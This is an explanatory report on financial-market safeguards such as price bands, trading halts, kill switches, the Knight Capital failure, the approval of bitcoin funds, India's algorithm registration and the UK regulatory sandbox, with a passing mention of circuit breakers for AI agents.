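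In May 2012 the SEC approved price bands, which prevent trades too far from a security's recent price. Exchanges phased them in from April 2013. Gerig and Murphy (2016) describe how they worked in an SEC staff study, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. Each security has a reference price, normally its average price over the past five minutes, which is updated only when that average has moved by at least 1%. The bands are 5% above and below the reference price for large companies, and 10% for most smaller ones. At the time of the study, both were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of the trading day and near the close.

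If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody may trade them below $95 or above $105. If the lowest asking price falls to $95 and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes. The limits move with the average price, so the shares can still halve in a day, but only in steps.

The SEC also tightened the market-wide halts. The old ones required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which the crash of 2010 had not quite reached. The new ones depend on the S&P 500:

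| Fall from the previous day's close | Effect on all US share trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Stops for 15 minutes |
| 20% | Stops for the rest of the day |

The two 15-minute halts apply only until 3:25 p.m.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Price bands limit how far a share's price can move, but a firm can ruin itself without moving any one price very far. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule for brokers, some of which had let high-speed traders send orders to exchanges without any checks. A broker must now have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. These controls work for any trading strategy, without anyone having to predict what it will do. But each broker sets its own limits,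 and its own chief executive certifies each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker involved in roughly a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its order system on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm was installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

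When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, the eighth server ran the old function. The function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but programmers had moved the code that counted them in 2005 and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million and within days needed a rescue by outside investors.

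The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm's positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop would have triggered almost at once. Instead, staff had to watch a screen that didn't show the limits. They had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made them run the old function too.

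Staff received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm had also had a warning ten months earlier, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. It fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. For 2012, the chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the reviews behind that certification had not covered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

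The halts for individual shares were no substitute for these controls. They did not then apply during the first 15 minutes of trading, when the error began, and only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% with Knight Capital doing most of the trading. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It was the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule required the right control, but the SEC did not establish that it was missing until after the loss.

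### Licences, testing and kill switches in Europe

In May 2013, Germany began requiring a licence for firms that used high-frequency trading with their own money on German markets. Many had not needed one before because they had no customers. The law also made traders label orders that came from algorithms and made exchanges charge for excessive numbers of orders. Through licensing, the supervisor knew which firms to inspect and could bar them from the market. It did not approve each trading program, whereas exchanges in India do.

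The EU applied similar rules across its markets in January 2018 under MiFID II, its main law on securities trading. Firms must test a trading algorithm outside the live market before using it, and test it again after substantial changes. They must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. A kill switch would have stopped Knight Capital's losses from growing, but it would not have undone completed trades. Pressing it after 45 minutes would still have left the firm with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

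A trading error at Citigroup in May 2022 showed that such controls can limit a mistake without fully stopping it. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the other $189 billion to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day. Partly because the algorithm was slow, it had sold only $1.4 billion, about 0.3% of the mistaken order, when the trader cancelled. Share prices in several European countries still dropped briefly. The trader had been able to dismiss a list of warnings without reading all of it. UK authorities, who had kept the MiFID II rules after Brexit, fined the bank £61.6 million.

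### When the bands added to the disorder

On Monday 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in Chinese shares, US markets opened with a rush to sell. Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on an exchange, were affected most. Such a fund normally costs about as much as its holdings, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, traders often could not tell what the holdings were worth. By 9:35, the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to SEC research reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

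The price bands then triggered 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, while 80% of such products had none. Trading in one fund that held some of the steadiest shares in the S&P 500 was halted five times in a row. The fund traded for less than two minutes of the first half-hour, and several times trading stopped again 15 seconds after it reopened.

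Part of the problem was how exchanges set the reference price at the start of the day. If a security had no opening trade, they used the midpoint between the best buy and sell quotes. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $39, but frightened dealers are offering to buy at $20 and sell at $40. The midpoint is $30, and a 10% band around it permits trades only between $27 and $33, which prevents the price from recovering to $39.

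The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) recounts that the exchanges later found most halts under the bands were in securities without an opening trade. Since July 2016 they have based the bands for those securities on the previous day's closing price. This reduced halts, but some securities that would once have halted now stayed open with a buy or sell quote outside the band, where nobody could accept it. From August 2014 to the end of 2016, the market averaged 141 such episodes a day lasting five minutes or more, and more than three-quarters of them had no trades.

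The market-wide halt failed in a different way. It did not require anyone to forecast a crash, but it relied on accurate prices. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 7.8%, which would have been enough to trigger the halt. The official index showed a fall of only 5.2%, because it used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that had not yet opened for trading.

The bands did not start the fall. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to halt than those with the smallest, and that funds whose buy and sell orders had thinned out most were five times more likely to halt than those whose orders had thinned out least. Without the bands, some of those sales might have gone through at prices as absurd as those of 2010. The halts did more harm afterwards, by keeping out traders who could have brought prices back into line. Differences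 between exchanges' procedures made this worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

### The market-wide halts of March 2020

The market-wide halts had their first real test when the pandemic reached the United States. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7% and all US share trading stopped for 15 minutes. These were the first market-wide halts since 1997. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though on three of the four days the index closed lower than when the halt began. The halts could not stop prices from falling on bad news, which gave investors good reason to think companies were worth less.

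One objection to halts is that they may cause the rush they are meant to stop, because investors sell early to avoid being trapped. A group of exchanges and trading firms looked for this effect in the March data and found no sign of it. Halts worked much worse in China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market hit the first limit within a quarter of an hour and the second about a minute after trading resumed. China suspended the system after four days of trading. Its two limits were so close together, and ordinary price swings there so large, that anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell that day. The US limits are further apart, which probably matters more than whether the first is set at 7% or 8%.

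### The dispute over source code

All these limits apply to what trading programs do, regardless of the code inside them. In late 2015 the CFTC proposed going further by requiring firms that used algorithms on futures markets to archive their source code (the instructions that programmers write). The CFTC and the Department of Justice would be able to inspect it without a subpoena, the legal demand that the CFTC normally needed.

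Supporters of the CFTC's plan argued that supervisors already had routine access to other trading records, and that after a crash they might need to know exactly what instructions a program contained. They also warned that evidence could disappear if firms did not have to keep old versions of their code. Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable secret and that government computers were not secure enough to hold it. They also argued that a subpoena let them object to unreasonable demands. In 2016 the CFTC revised the plan so that staff would need a vote of the commissioners or a subpoena to obtain the code, but critics were still not satisfied.

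In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three principles by three votes to two. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading, to check all electronic orders before executing them, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The majority thought detailed rules would soon be out of date. The two dissenters objected that the principles left too much to the exchanges and added little to what exchanges already did.

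The privacy argument was reasonable but did not rule out keeping the code in the firm's own archive. A stronger objection is that code alone often reveals little about the danger. In 2010 an inspector could have seen from the code that the selling program ignored price, but the harm depended on how many buyers were in the market that afternoon. At Knight Capital, the new code worked correctly on seven servers, and a reviewer would have had to find out what was still on the eighth. Because code is more useful for explaining an accident than for preventing one, the case for requiring firms to keep it is stronger than the case for routine inspection.

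### The audit trail

In July 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to record every order, change and trade in US shares and options and link each one to a customer. The exchanges missed the first deadline in 2017 and replaced their contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash that had shown the need for it. SEC staff used the data to study the frenzied trading in shares of the retailer GameStop in early 2021. But the database does not cover futures, so it would not have contained the order for 75,000 E-minis.

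The audit trail also cost far more than planned. In 2016 it was expected to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but its 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). A court struck down the funding plan in July 2025 but gave the SEC time to respond, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported. The SEC approved a new funding plan in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026).

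Later in March 2026 the SEC (2026) capped spending and let the exchanges delete data more than three years old. It expected the main changes to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. In April the SEC (2026) opened a review of the whole system, citing privacy, security and cost. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, blamed the overruns on poor governance in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. It wants the SEC to run the database and pay for it from the SEC's own budget. SIFMA's members would benefit from paying less, but the exchanges did have little reason to economise while they could pass much of the bill to brokers.

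The three-year limit would have been awkward in Sarao's case, because prosecutors charged him almost five years after the crash.

### What the limits gained and cost

Supervisors were able to limit prices and orders within weeks of the 2010 crash, even though its causes were still in dispute. Since price bands arrived in 2013, exchanges have not had to cancel share trades on anything near the scale seen in 2010. This record is encouraging but still weak evidence, because 13 years without a repeat are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 21%, by the calculation statisticians use for loans with no defaults.

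A limit in one market can also disturb another. In October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes in early Asian trading. Currency dealers have no common trading halt, but sterling futures do, and futures trading paused. Central bank officials who investigated thought the pause might have made matters worse, because some banks used futures prices to set their own quotes and stopped dealing when those prices were unavailable.

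The safeguards can also fail. In June 2024 a software fault affected the price bands that US exchanges rely on, and Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each traded at about $185. Exchanges halted trading and cancelled the trades.

Much of the harm came from flaws that supervisors could have fixed earlier. A faulty reference price was easy to correct once the trading halts of 2015 had exposed it, and a rehearsal with missing opening trades might have exposed it sooner. Share markets had advantages that people who propose circuit breakers for AI agents may not have. Every order had to pass through a broker and a trading venue that could block it, and a public price usually showed within seconds that something was wrong.

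## What happened when crypto products needed approval before sale?

High-frequency traders never needed approval to start trading, but for a quarter of a century US futures exchanges needed approval to list a new contract. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Congress dropped the approval requirement for futures before bitcoin existed, while the SEC still had to approve new kinds of exchange-traded fund. Bitcoin products are therefore about as close as financial history comes to a test of pre-approval, because the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, dealt with the same asset under opposite rules.

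### The economic purpose test

*License to Deal* (Omarova, 2012) describes how the old system worked. In 1974 the House of Representatives wanted to ban any futures contract that did not help businesses to hedge (protect themselves against price changes) or to find a fair price. The exchanges objected that nobody could predict how people would use a new product. The Senate replaced the House's test with a vaguer one: trading must not be contrary to the public interest. But the two chambers said in their joint report that the public interest test included the House's test of economic purpose, and the CFTC applied both.

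An exchange had to show that businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing more than occasionally. It also had to justify the terms, such as where sellers would deliver the goods, and prove that it could police the trading. The CFTC could judge this without a loss history because it was assessing who needed the contract and whether someone could rig the price, not how much traders might lose. A grain contract that required delivery in a town with few buyers and sellers would fail on the second point, since one trader could buy up the local grain.

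Omarova found it hard to tell how strictly the CFTC applied the test. The agency could order changes to a contract's terms but seldom did, because the threat was usually enough. From 1983 it generally had up to a year to decide on a contract. In 1997 it introduced a ten-day procedure for some contracts and a 45-day one for the rest, but the exchanges still complained that private swaps and exchanges abroad faced no such wait. In November 1999, after three large exchanges petitioned for a change, the CFTC allowed self-certification. Congress confirmed this in the December 2000 Act that also excluded most swaps from CFTC oversight. Exchanges can still request approval, but the CFTC noted in 2024 that they typically certify instead.

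The test applied to contracts traded on exchanges, but dealers traded credit default swaps privately. We therefore can't tell from the test's record whether pre-approval would have prevented the losses at AIG.

### Proposals to bring approval back

After the financial crisis, Omarova proposed licensing complex products such as derivatives and securitisations. A firm would have to show that its product had a useful economic purpose, that the firm could manage the risks, and that the product would not make the financial system more fragile. A new commission would have 90 days to decide and could extend that period three times, to almost a year. A serious review of a firm's ability to manage risk might have helped with AIG, which sold swaps without modelling the collateral it might have to hand over. Judging a product's effect on the whole system would have been much harder, because it requires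 the kind of forecast that supervisors had been unable to make.

*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012) proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The new agency would approve a financial product if people were likely to use it more for hedging than for speculation. The idea comes from insurance law. Fire insurance on a house reduces a risk if the owner buys it, but creates one if a stranger buys the same contract. The agency would therefore have to predict who would buy a product, because it couldn't classify the product from the contract alone.

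Posner and Weyl worked out how such an agency would probably have treated some well-known products when they were new:

| Product | Likely decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | Approve | Spread risk, little use to speculators |
| Commodity futures | Approve | Let farmers and buyers hedge |
| House-price derivatives | Approve | Let homeowners hedge |
| Credit default swaps | Approve only for owners of the debt | Other buyers are speculating |
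| Interest-rate swaps | Refuse | Mostly speculation |
| Share options | Refuse | Mostly speculation and tax avoidance |
| CDOs | Refuse | Used to get around rules and ratings |

Refusing to approve CDOs would have prevented enormous losses, but refusing interest-rate swaps looks like a mistake, because companies routinely use them to fix the cost of a variable-rate loan. Posner and Weyl argued that people could hedge just as easily by trading the underlying debt, though that is seldom practical for an ordinary borrower.

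Posner and Weyl's closest case was a derivative that would pay out according to countries' national income. One estimate put the benefit of steadier incomes at about $400 per American. The economist Alp Simsek then assumed that buyers would disagree about growth as much as professional forecasters do, and calculated that their bets against each other would cost thousands of dollars per person. The result depends almost entirely on a guess about who would trade and why. Such guesses can be far off. House-price derivatives, listed in Chicago in 2006, attracted only $612 million of positions over the next year and a half. Posner and Weyl conceded that an agency would have overestimated both the benefits and the costs.

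### What can an approver know?

In *FDA for Financial Innovation?*, the economist John Cochrane (2012) argued that the comparison with medicines fails. He pointed out that the FDA has a clear definition of success and can run clinical trials, while economists have disagreed for 400 years about which share trading is harmful speculation. Bank supervisors and tax authorities often need ten years or more to notice how firms use a product to get around the rules, so Cochrane saw no way for a panel of experts to foresee this.

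Cochrane called this a logical proof that the idea couldn't work, but he overlooked that pre-approval puts the burden of proof on the firm. A supervisor who does not understand a product can wait until the firm explains it. This helps when the firm knows more than the supervisor, but not when the firm is sincerely wrong, as many dealers were about default correlation. The Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argued that an agency in 1998 would not have seen the danger building up in subprime lending. That is probably right, since the supervisors who did study securitisation in those years came to rely on credit ratings.

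Approvers can also refuse good products. The International Center for Law & Economics recalled that Massachusetts once banned sales of Apple's first public shares because state regulators thought the price was too high. Officials have a reason to refuse too readily, since the public blames them for a disaster but rarely for a useful product that never appears. Posner and Weyl thought delay would do less harm in finance than in medicine, because investors can already hedge most risks with existing products. They and Omarova had a weaker answer to the objection that business would move abroad, and accepted that other financial centres would need similar rules.

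### Bitcoin futures: launch without approval

On 1 December 2017, two Chicago exchanges, CME and Cboe, self-certified futures on bitcoin, whose price had risen about tenfold that year. The CFTC (2018) explained that it could block a self-certification only on narrow grounds, such as a false statement, and had found none. The process did not provide for public comment.

The agency still had some influence. CFTC staff had talked with Cboe for four months and with CME for six weeks, and both exchanges changed their contracts at the staff's request (CFTC, 2017). The exchanges agreed to get trading data from the platforms where people traded actual bitcoin, and to report any trader whose position exceeded a low threshold of at most five bitcoins. The CFTC stressed that none of this amounted to approval.

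The most important protection was the initial margin, the deposit that each trader had to make. The clearing houses set it at 47% for CME's contract and 44% for Cboe's, more than ten times the rate for corn. A trader with a $100,000 position at CME had to deposit $47,000, so the price could fall by 47% between two daily settlements before the deposit ran out. Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value over the next year, but even on its worst day since then, in March 2020, it fell by a little under 40%. Like the flat capital charge on banks' crypto holdings, a margin this high works without a good estimate of how likely a crash is.

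The futures industry's trade association had a reasonable complaint about who would pay if the deposits weren't enough. According to LexBlog's summary, the association told the CFTC in a letter that a one-day process was ill-suited to such a novel product, and warned that the clearing houses' members would bear more of the losses than the exchanges. A bank that avoided bitcoin could therefore lose money on it through the shared default fund. The CFTC replied that it had no power to demand a separate fund. These losses haven't occurred, though high margins may be the reason.

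The CFTC also argued that if it blocked the futures, people would still trade bitcoin and the agency would have no view of the market. This was partly an excuse, since the decision was already settled by law, but the data proved useful, especially to the SEC.

### Why the SEC refused bitcoin funds

A spot bitcoin fund holds bitcoin itself, and investors buy its shares through an ordinary brokerage account. Before an exchange could list one, the SEC had to find that the exchange's rules were designed to prevent fraud and manipulation. On 10 March 2017 the SEC refused the first application, for a fund set up by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, because the main markets for bitcoin were unregulated, according to Reed Smith's *Financial Regulatory Report* (2017).

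In another refusal that month, the SEC (2017) said that the exchange listing the fund needed agreements to share surveillance data with significant, regulated markets for bitcoin or bitcoin derivatives. A trader could buy shares in the fund, push up the price of bitcoin on an overseas platform, and then sell the shares at a profit. The exchange would see only two ordinary share trades. To detect the scheme, it would need to know who was buying bitcoin on the overseas platform.

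The SEC later defined a market of significant size as one where anyone trying to manipulate the fund would probably also have to trade, and where the fund's own trading was unlikely to become the main influence on prices. A small regulated market would not qualify, because a manipulator could avoid it.

The commissioners reviewed the Winklevoss application afresh and refused it again in July 2018. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Bats BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Setting Aside Action* (2018), they put the burden of proof on the exchange. The exchange had argued that bitcoin was unusually hard to manipulate because people traded it continuously worldwide, but the commissioners found no support for this in the evidence. They also said that they were not judging whether bitcoin had value as an investment, and that the new futures markets might one day be large enough to meet the test.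 A month later the SEC turned down more funds, noting in one case that the exchange had offered no evidence about the size of those markets.

The SEC's refusals protected investors from one kind of product but not from bitcoin. Canada allowed a spot bitcoin fund in February 2021. Many Americans bought shares in the Grayscale Bitcoin Trust, which traded outside the main exchanges. Investors could not redeem their shares for bitcoin, so the share price could drift far from the value of the trust's holdings. In December 2022, shares backed by $100 of bitcoin sold for little more than $50. This discount is one of the clearer costs of the refusals, and it fell on the small investors the SEC was trying to protect.

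### The Grayscale ruling

In 2021 the SEC allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, and in 2022 it approved two more under the same legal procedure that applied to spot funds. It reasoned that CME could detect manipulation of its own futures. Grayscale had asked to turn its trust into an exchange-traded fund, and it sued when the SEC refused in June 2022.

According to Tonkovic (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington had to decide whether Grayscale's product was similar to the two futures funds. Grayscale had shown that spot and futures prices were 99.9% correlated, which the SEC did not dispute. Anyone manipulating the price of bitcoin would therefore affect both kinds of fund, and CME's surveillance would be about equally likely to detect the manipulation in either case. In August 2023 the court unanimously overturned the SEC's refusal. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that the SEC had "failed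 to explain its different treatment of similar products" (quoted by Katten).

The court did not find that bitcoin was safe, that manipulation was unlikely, or that the SEC had to approve the fund. Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) noted that the ruling did not change the test. The SEC could have looked for a better reason to refuse, or reconsidered the futures funds. Dechert's *D.C. Circuit Finds SEC Acted "Arbitrarily and Capriciously"* (2023) described the agency as facing two difficult options.

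The case shows how an approval can commit an agency to more than it intended. By approving futures funds, the SEC had in effect made them the comparison for spot funds. To reject spot funds, it then needed evidence that the two differed, which it did not have.

### From approval to general standards

On 10 January 2024 the SEC approved 11 spot bitcoin funds by three votes to two. It relied on its own analysis of prices, not on a finding that CME met its definition of a significant market. The analysis showed that CME futures and bitcoin moved closely together, with a correlation of about 98% on hourly data. Manipulation of bitcoin would therefore probably show up at CME, which could share its data. The evidence for approving the funds came from the futures that had been self-certified in 2017. The SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, said the agency was not endorsing bitcoin.

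In September 2025 the SEC approved general listing standards, so exchanges no longer need a separate decision for each fund that meets them. A fund can qualify in several ways, such as by holding a token on which a regulated exchange has offered futures for at least six months, if the exchanges can share surveillance data. The standards can cut the wait from as much as 240 days to about 75. Funds holding smaller tokens, such as Solana and Litecoin, began trading in October.

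The new standards save the SEC from repeating the same review. But they also let an exchange self-certify futures on a new token, wait six months, and open the way for a fund that small investors can buy, without any authority having to decide that the token's market is hard to manipulate. The CFTC can still object to futures that are easy to manipulate, but it has little time to do so before trading starts. The six months will produce some trading data, though not necessarily from a bad period, and the standards don't require anyone to study the data before the fund is listed.

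### How the funds have fared

By early October 2025 the US spot bitcoin funds held more than $150 billion. Investors had gained from competition between the funds. Grayscale's trust had charged 2% a year before its conversion, while most of the new funds charged about 0.25%. The gap between Grayscale's share price and the value of its bitcoin had almost disappeared.

On Friday 10 October, a threat of new US tariffs on China set off a sell-off in crypto markets. Bitcoin fell by about 14% during the day, and some smaller tokens briefly lost more than half their value. Many traders on offshore platforms had borrowed heavily to increase their bets, and the platforms closed about $19 billion of these traders' positions within 24 hours. The bitcoin funds did not add to this forced selling, because they hold bitcoin without borrowing against it. When the stock market reopened on Monday, investors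 withdrew only about $0.3 billion from the funds.

That was a mild test, however, because the worst of the fall came after regular share trading had ended on Friday, and part of it had reversed by Monday. The longer decline that followed was a harder test. Investors withdrew about $3.5 billion in November, and by early February 2026 bitcoin had lost roughly half its value since October. The funds worked as described, meeting withdrawals and continuing to track the price, so people who had bought at the peak lost about half their money.

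The SEC had spent years on the risk of manipulation, but these events provide little evidence about it. They also haven't tested the funds' reliance on a single company, Coinbase, to store most of their bitcoin. The SEC considered each fund's application on its own merits, but a serious failure at Coinbase would affect many funds at once.

### Licensing the firm instead of the product

New York and Japan focused on the firms that held customers' tokens. Since 2015, most crypto businesses serving New Yorkers have needed either a permit called the BitLicense or a state trust charter. The state's financial supervisor checks a firm's capital, security and protection of customers' assets, and firms also need its approval before offering any materially new product. Several exchanges, including Kraken, left the state rather than apply, and the supervisor approved only about 25 firms in the first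 five years.

New Yorkers thus had less choice, but the exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, had no New York licence and did not officially serve customers there. State approval did not guarantee that customers' money was safe. Gemini, a crypto exchange with a New York trust charter, ran a programme that lent customers' tokens to the firm Genesis in return for interest. A few days after FTX failed, Genesis froze withdrawals while it owed Gemini's customers about $900 million. They got their tokens back in 2024, after a year and a half, and the state fined Gemini $37 million for failings that included poor checks on Genesis.

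Japan is a cleaner comparison, because FTX had a subsidiary there. Japan introduced registration for crypto exchanges in 2017, after hackers emptied the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox, and tightened the rules in 2020 after another large theft. Exchanges must keep customers' tokens separate from their own and store at least 95% of them offline to protect them from hackers. They must hold enough of their own tokens to cover the rest, and place customers' cash in trust.

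FTX's main international exchange had let an affiliated trading firm use customers' deposits, leaving a shortfall of roughly $8 billion. FTX Japan still had its customers' assets. On 10 November 2022, the day before the group filed for bankruptcy, the Japanese supervisor ordered the subsidiary to keep its assets in the country. The subsidiary's customers could withdraw their tokens from 21 February 2023.

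A customer with one bitcoin did much better at FTX Japan than at the international exchange. The FTX Japan customer could withdraw the bitcoin after about three months, when it was worth roughly $24,000, and was free to keep it. The international customer had a claim for $16,871, the price of a bitcoin on the day of the bankruptcy filing. Customers with small claims received about 119% of that amount, or about $20,000, in February 2025, when a bitcoin cost about $96,000.

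The Japanese rules protected customers without anyone having to estimate how likely FTX was to fail. Separating assets in a similar way protected customers of LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange that FTX owned and the CFTC supervised. But separating assets doesn't prevent theft. In May 2024 thieves took about 48 billion yen ($300 million) of bitcoin from another registered Japanese exchange, DMM Bitcoin. Its parent group paid to replace the bitcoin, and the exchange then closed.

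### Banks and stablecoins

US banks needed a less formal kind of permission. In November 2021 the OCC told national banks to obtain a written statement of non-objection before starting certain crypto activities, such as storing customers' tokens. In 2022 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve told their banks to give notice first. A bank had to show that it could manage the risks, a requirement similar to Omarova's test of institutional capacity.

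In practice, supervisors often gave no answer. The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2023 that the agency had asked some banks to pause their crypto plans without setting a deadline for its response. An open-ended pause does not give a bank reasons it can answer or challenge, as a refusal would. The pauses probably kept some risk out of banks, but they produced no evidence about which activities were dangerous.

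Meanwhile, a more familiar activity, taking ordinary dollar deposits, brought down Silvergate, a California bank that specialised in deposits from crypto firms. When FTX failed, almost all of its depositors had the same reason to leave at the same time, and customers withdrew about $8 billion in a single quarter. The bank had to sell bonds at a loss to pay them, and it announced in March 2023 that it would close.

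All three agencies withdrew their requirements in March and April 2025. Banks may now begin permitted crypto activities without asking first, and examiners review them afterwards.

The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, will generally allow only approved firms to issue dollar stablecoins in the United States. Issuers must back each dollar of tokens with at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits and short-term government debt, and publish details of this reserve every month. If an issuer fails, token holders have first claim on the reserve. To keep applications from going unanswered, the Act treats an application as approved if the agency has not decided within 120 days of receiving a complete one. An overworked agency might therefore approve a weak issuer by default.

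Much depends on the detailed rules, because the Act still permits large bank deposits and leaves it to the agencies to limit how much an issuer can keep at one bank. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC briefly fell to about 88 cents because its issuer had $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion reserve in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. Congress gave the agencies until July 2026 to write their rules. The FDIC published a first proposal, on applications, in December 2025, and the OCC proposed broader rules on reserves and capital in February 2026. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027, so as of December 2026 there is almost no experience of its approval system in practice, and none during a run.

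### India's approval of trading algorithms

All these authorities approved products or firms. India's securities supervisor, SEBI, has gone further by requiring exchanges to approve the automated programs that small investors use to trade. It published the rule in February 2025, after brokers began letting customers connect their own or purchased programs directly to the brokers' systems. SEBI postponed full application until April 2026 because of delays in adapting those systems.

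A broker must get the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers, and every order from the algorithm carries an identifying tag. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if they send more than a set number of orders a second, initially ten. Firms that sell algorithms must register with the exchange. The exchange must have a kill switch that can stop the orders from one algorithm while other trading continues.

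SEBI treats algorithms differently depending on whether users can see how they work. If the logic is open, so that a user could reproduce the decisions, registration is fairly simple. If it is hidden, the provider must hold a licence as a research analyst, keep a report explaining the strategy, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. This makes a named person or firm answerable for a program that the exchange can't fully inspect. Re-registration would be awkward for a program that learns from each day's trading, because the rule works only if someone can tell when the logic has changed.

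There is no good evidence yet of the rule's effect. SEBI found that 91% of individuals who traded share derivatives in the year to March 2025 lost money, but that was before the rule applied. SEBI also restricted options trading from late 2024, so even if losses fell clearly, it would be hard to know whether approving algorithms was the cause.

An earlier Indian rule gives some reason to doubt the value of approvals. Exchanges already had to approve the algorithms of brokers and large investors, yet in July 2025 SEBI accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an Indian share index. Jane Street denies it. The alleged scheme combined large trades in shares with much larger positions in options, and checking each program separately would probably not have revealed it. The tags may be more useful than the approvals, because they let an exchange trace a flood of bad orders to one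 program and stop it within minutes.

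## Do regulatory sandboxes reveal risk?

A sandbox, or small supervised trial, lets an authority see a product in use before deciding whether to allow a full launch. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox in June 2016. Its main aim was to promote competition, and learning about new risks was secondary.

### How the UK sandbox works

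The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) proposed five entry tests. The product had to belong to financial services, be genuinely new and offer customers a likely benefit. The firm had to explain why it needed a sandbox and show that it had studied the rules and the risks. In the first year, the FCA ran two six-month test periods and gave every firm a case officer.

Most entrants were start-ups without a licence. The FCA gave them a restricted one, which limited their business to the volume in their test plan. Firms that already had a licence could get individual guidance, a waiver of some rules, or a letter in which the FCA promised not to punish them over the test if they kept to its terms.

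The FCA set most customer safeguards case by case. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Firms that tested automated investment advice usually needed a qualified adviser to check it. Every firm needed a plan for ending the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. After the test, each firm wrote a report and could ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence.

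Some of these safeguards can reveal risk as well as limit it. If an adviser reviews 500 automated recommendations and corrects 20, the supervisor learns that the error rate is about 4% before anyone has lost money. This is probably the most useful thing a sandbox can do, but the FCA's review of the first year included no such rates.

Other tests could reveal much less. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital, and the test showed that demand was higher than the firm had expected. But the promise is dangerous when hardly any homes are selling. If the firm had 100 customers with homes worth £300,000 each, it might then have to lend £28.5 million at once. A six-month test in an ordinary market can't show how likely that is.

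### What the studies measured

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups of firms. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of those had tested or were testing a product. In the first group, 75% of firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that finished received investment during or after the test, and around a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly.

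These figures measure firms' progress towards the market. The FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but it did not count customers harmed or dangerous products stopped. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. The FCA concluded that the sandbox had helped firms reach the market sooner, but it relied on what firms told it and did not compare authorisation times.

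The tests provided some information about risks. In one trial of transfers from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency, every payment arrived within an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. Across similar trials, the FCA found that swings in the currency's value, uncertain timing and a shortage of exchanges limited how well the method worked. A firm could have listed most of these problems in advance, but a live test shows how much they matter.

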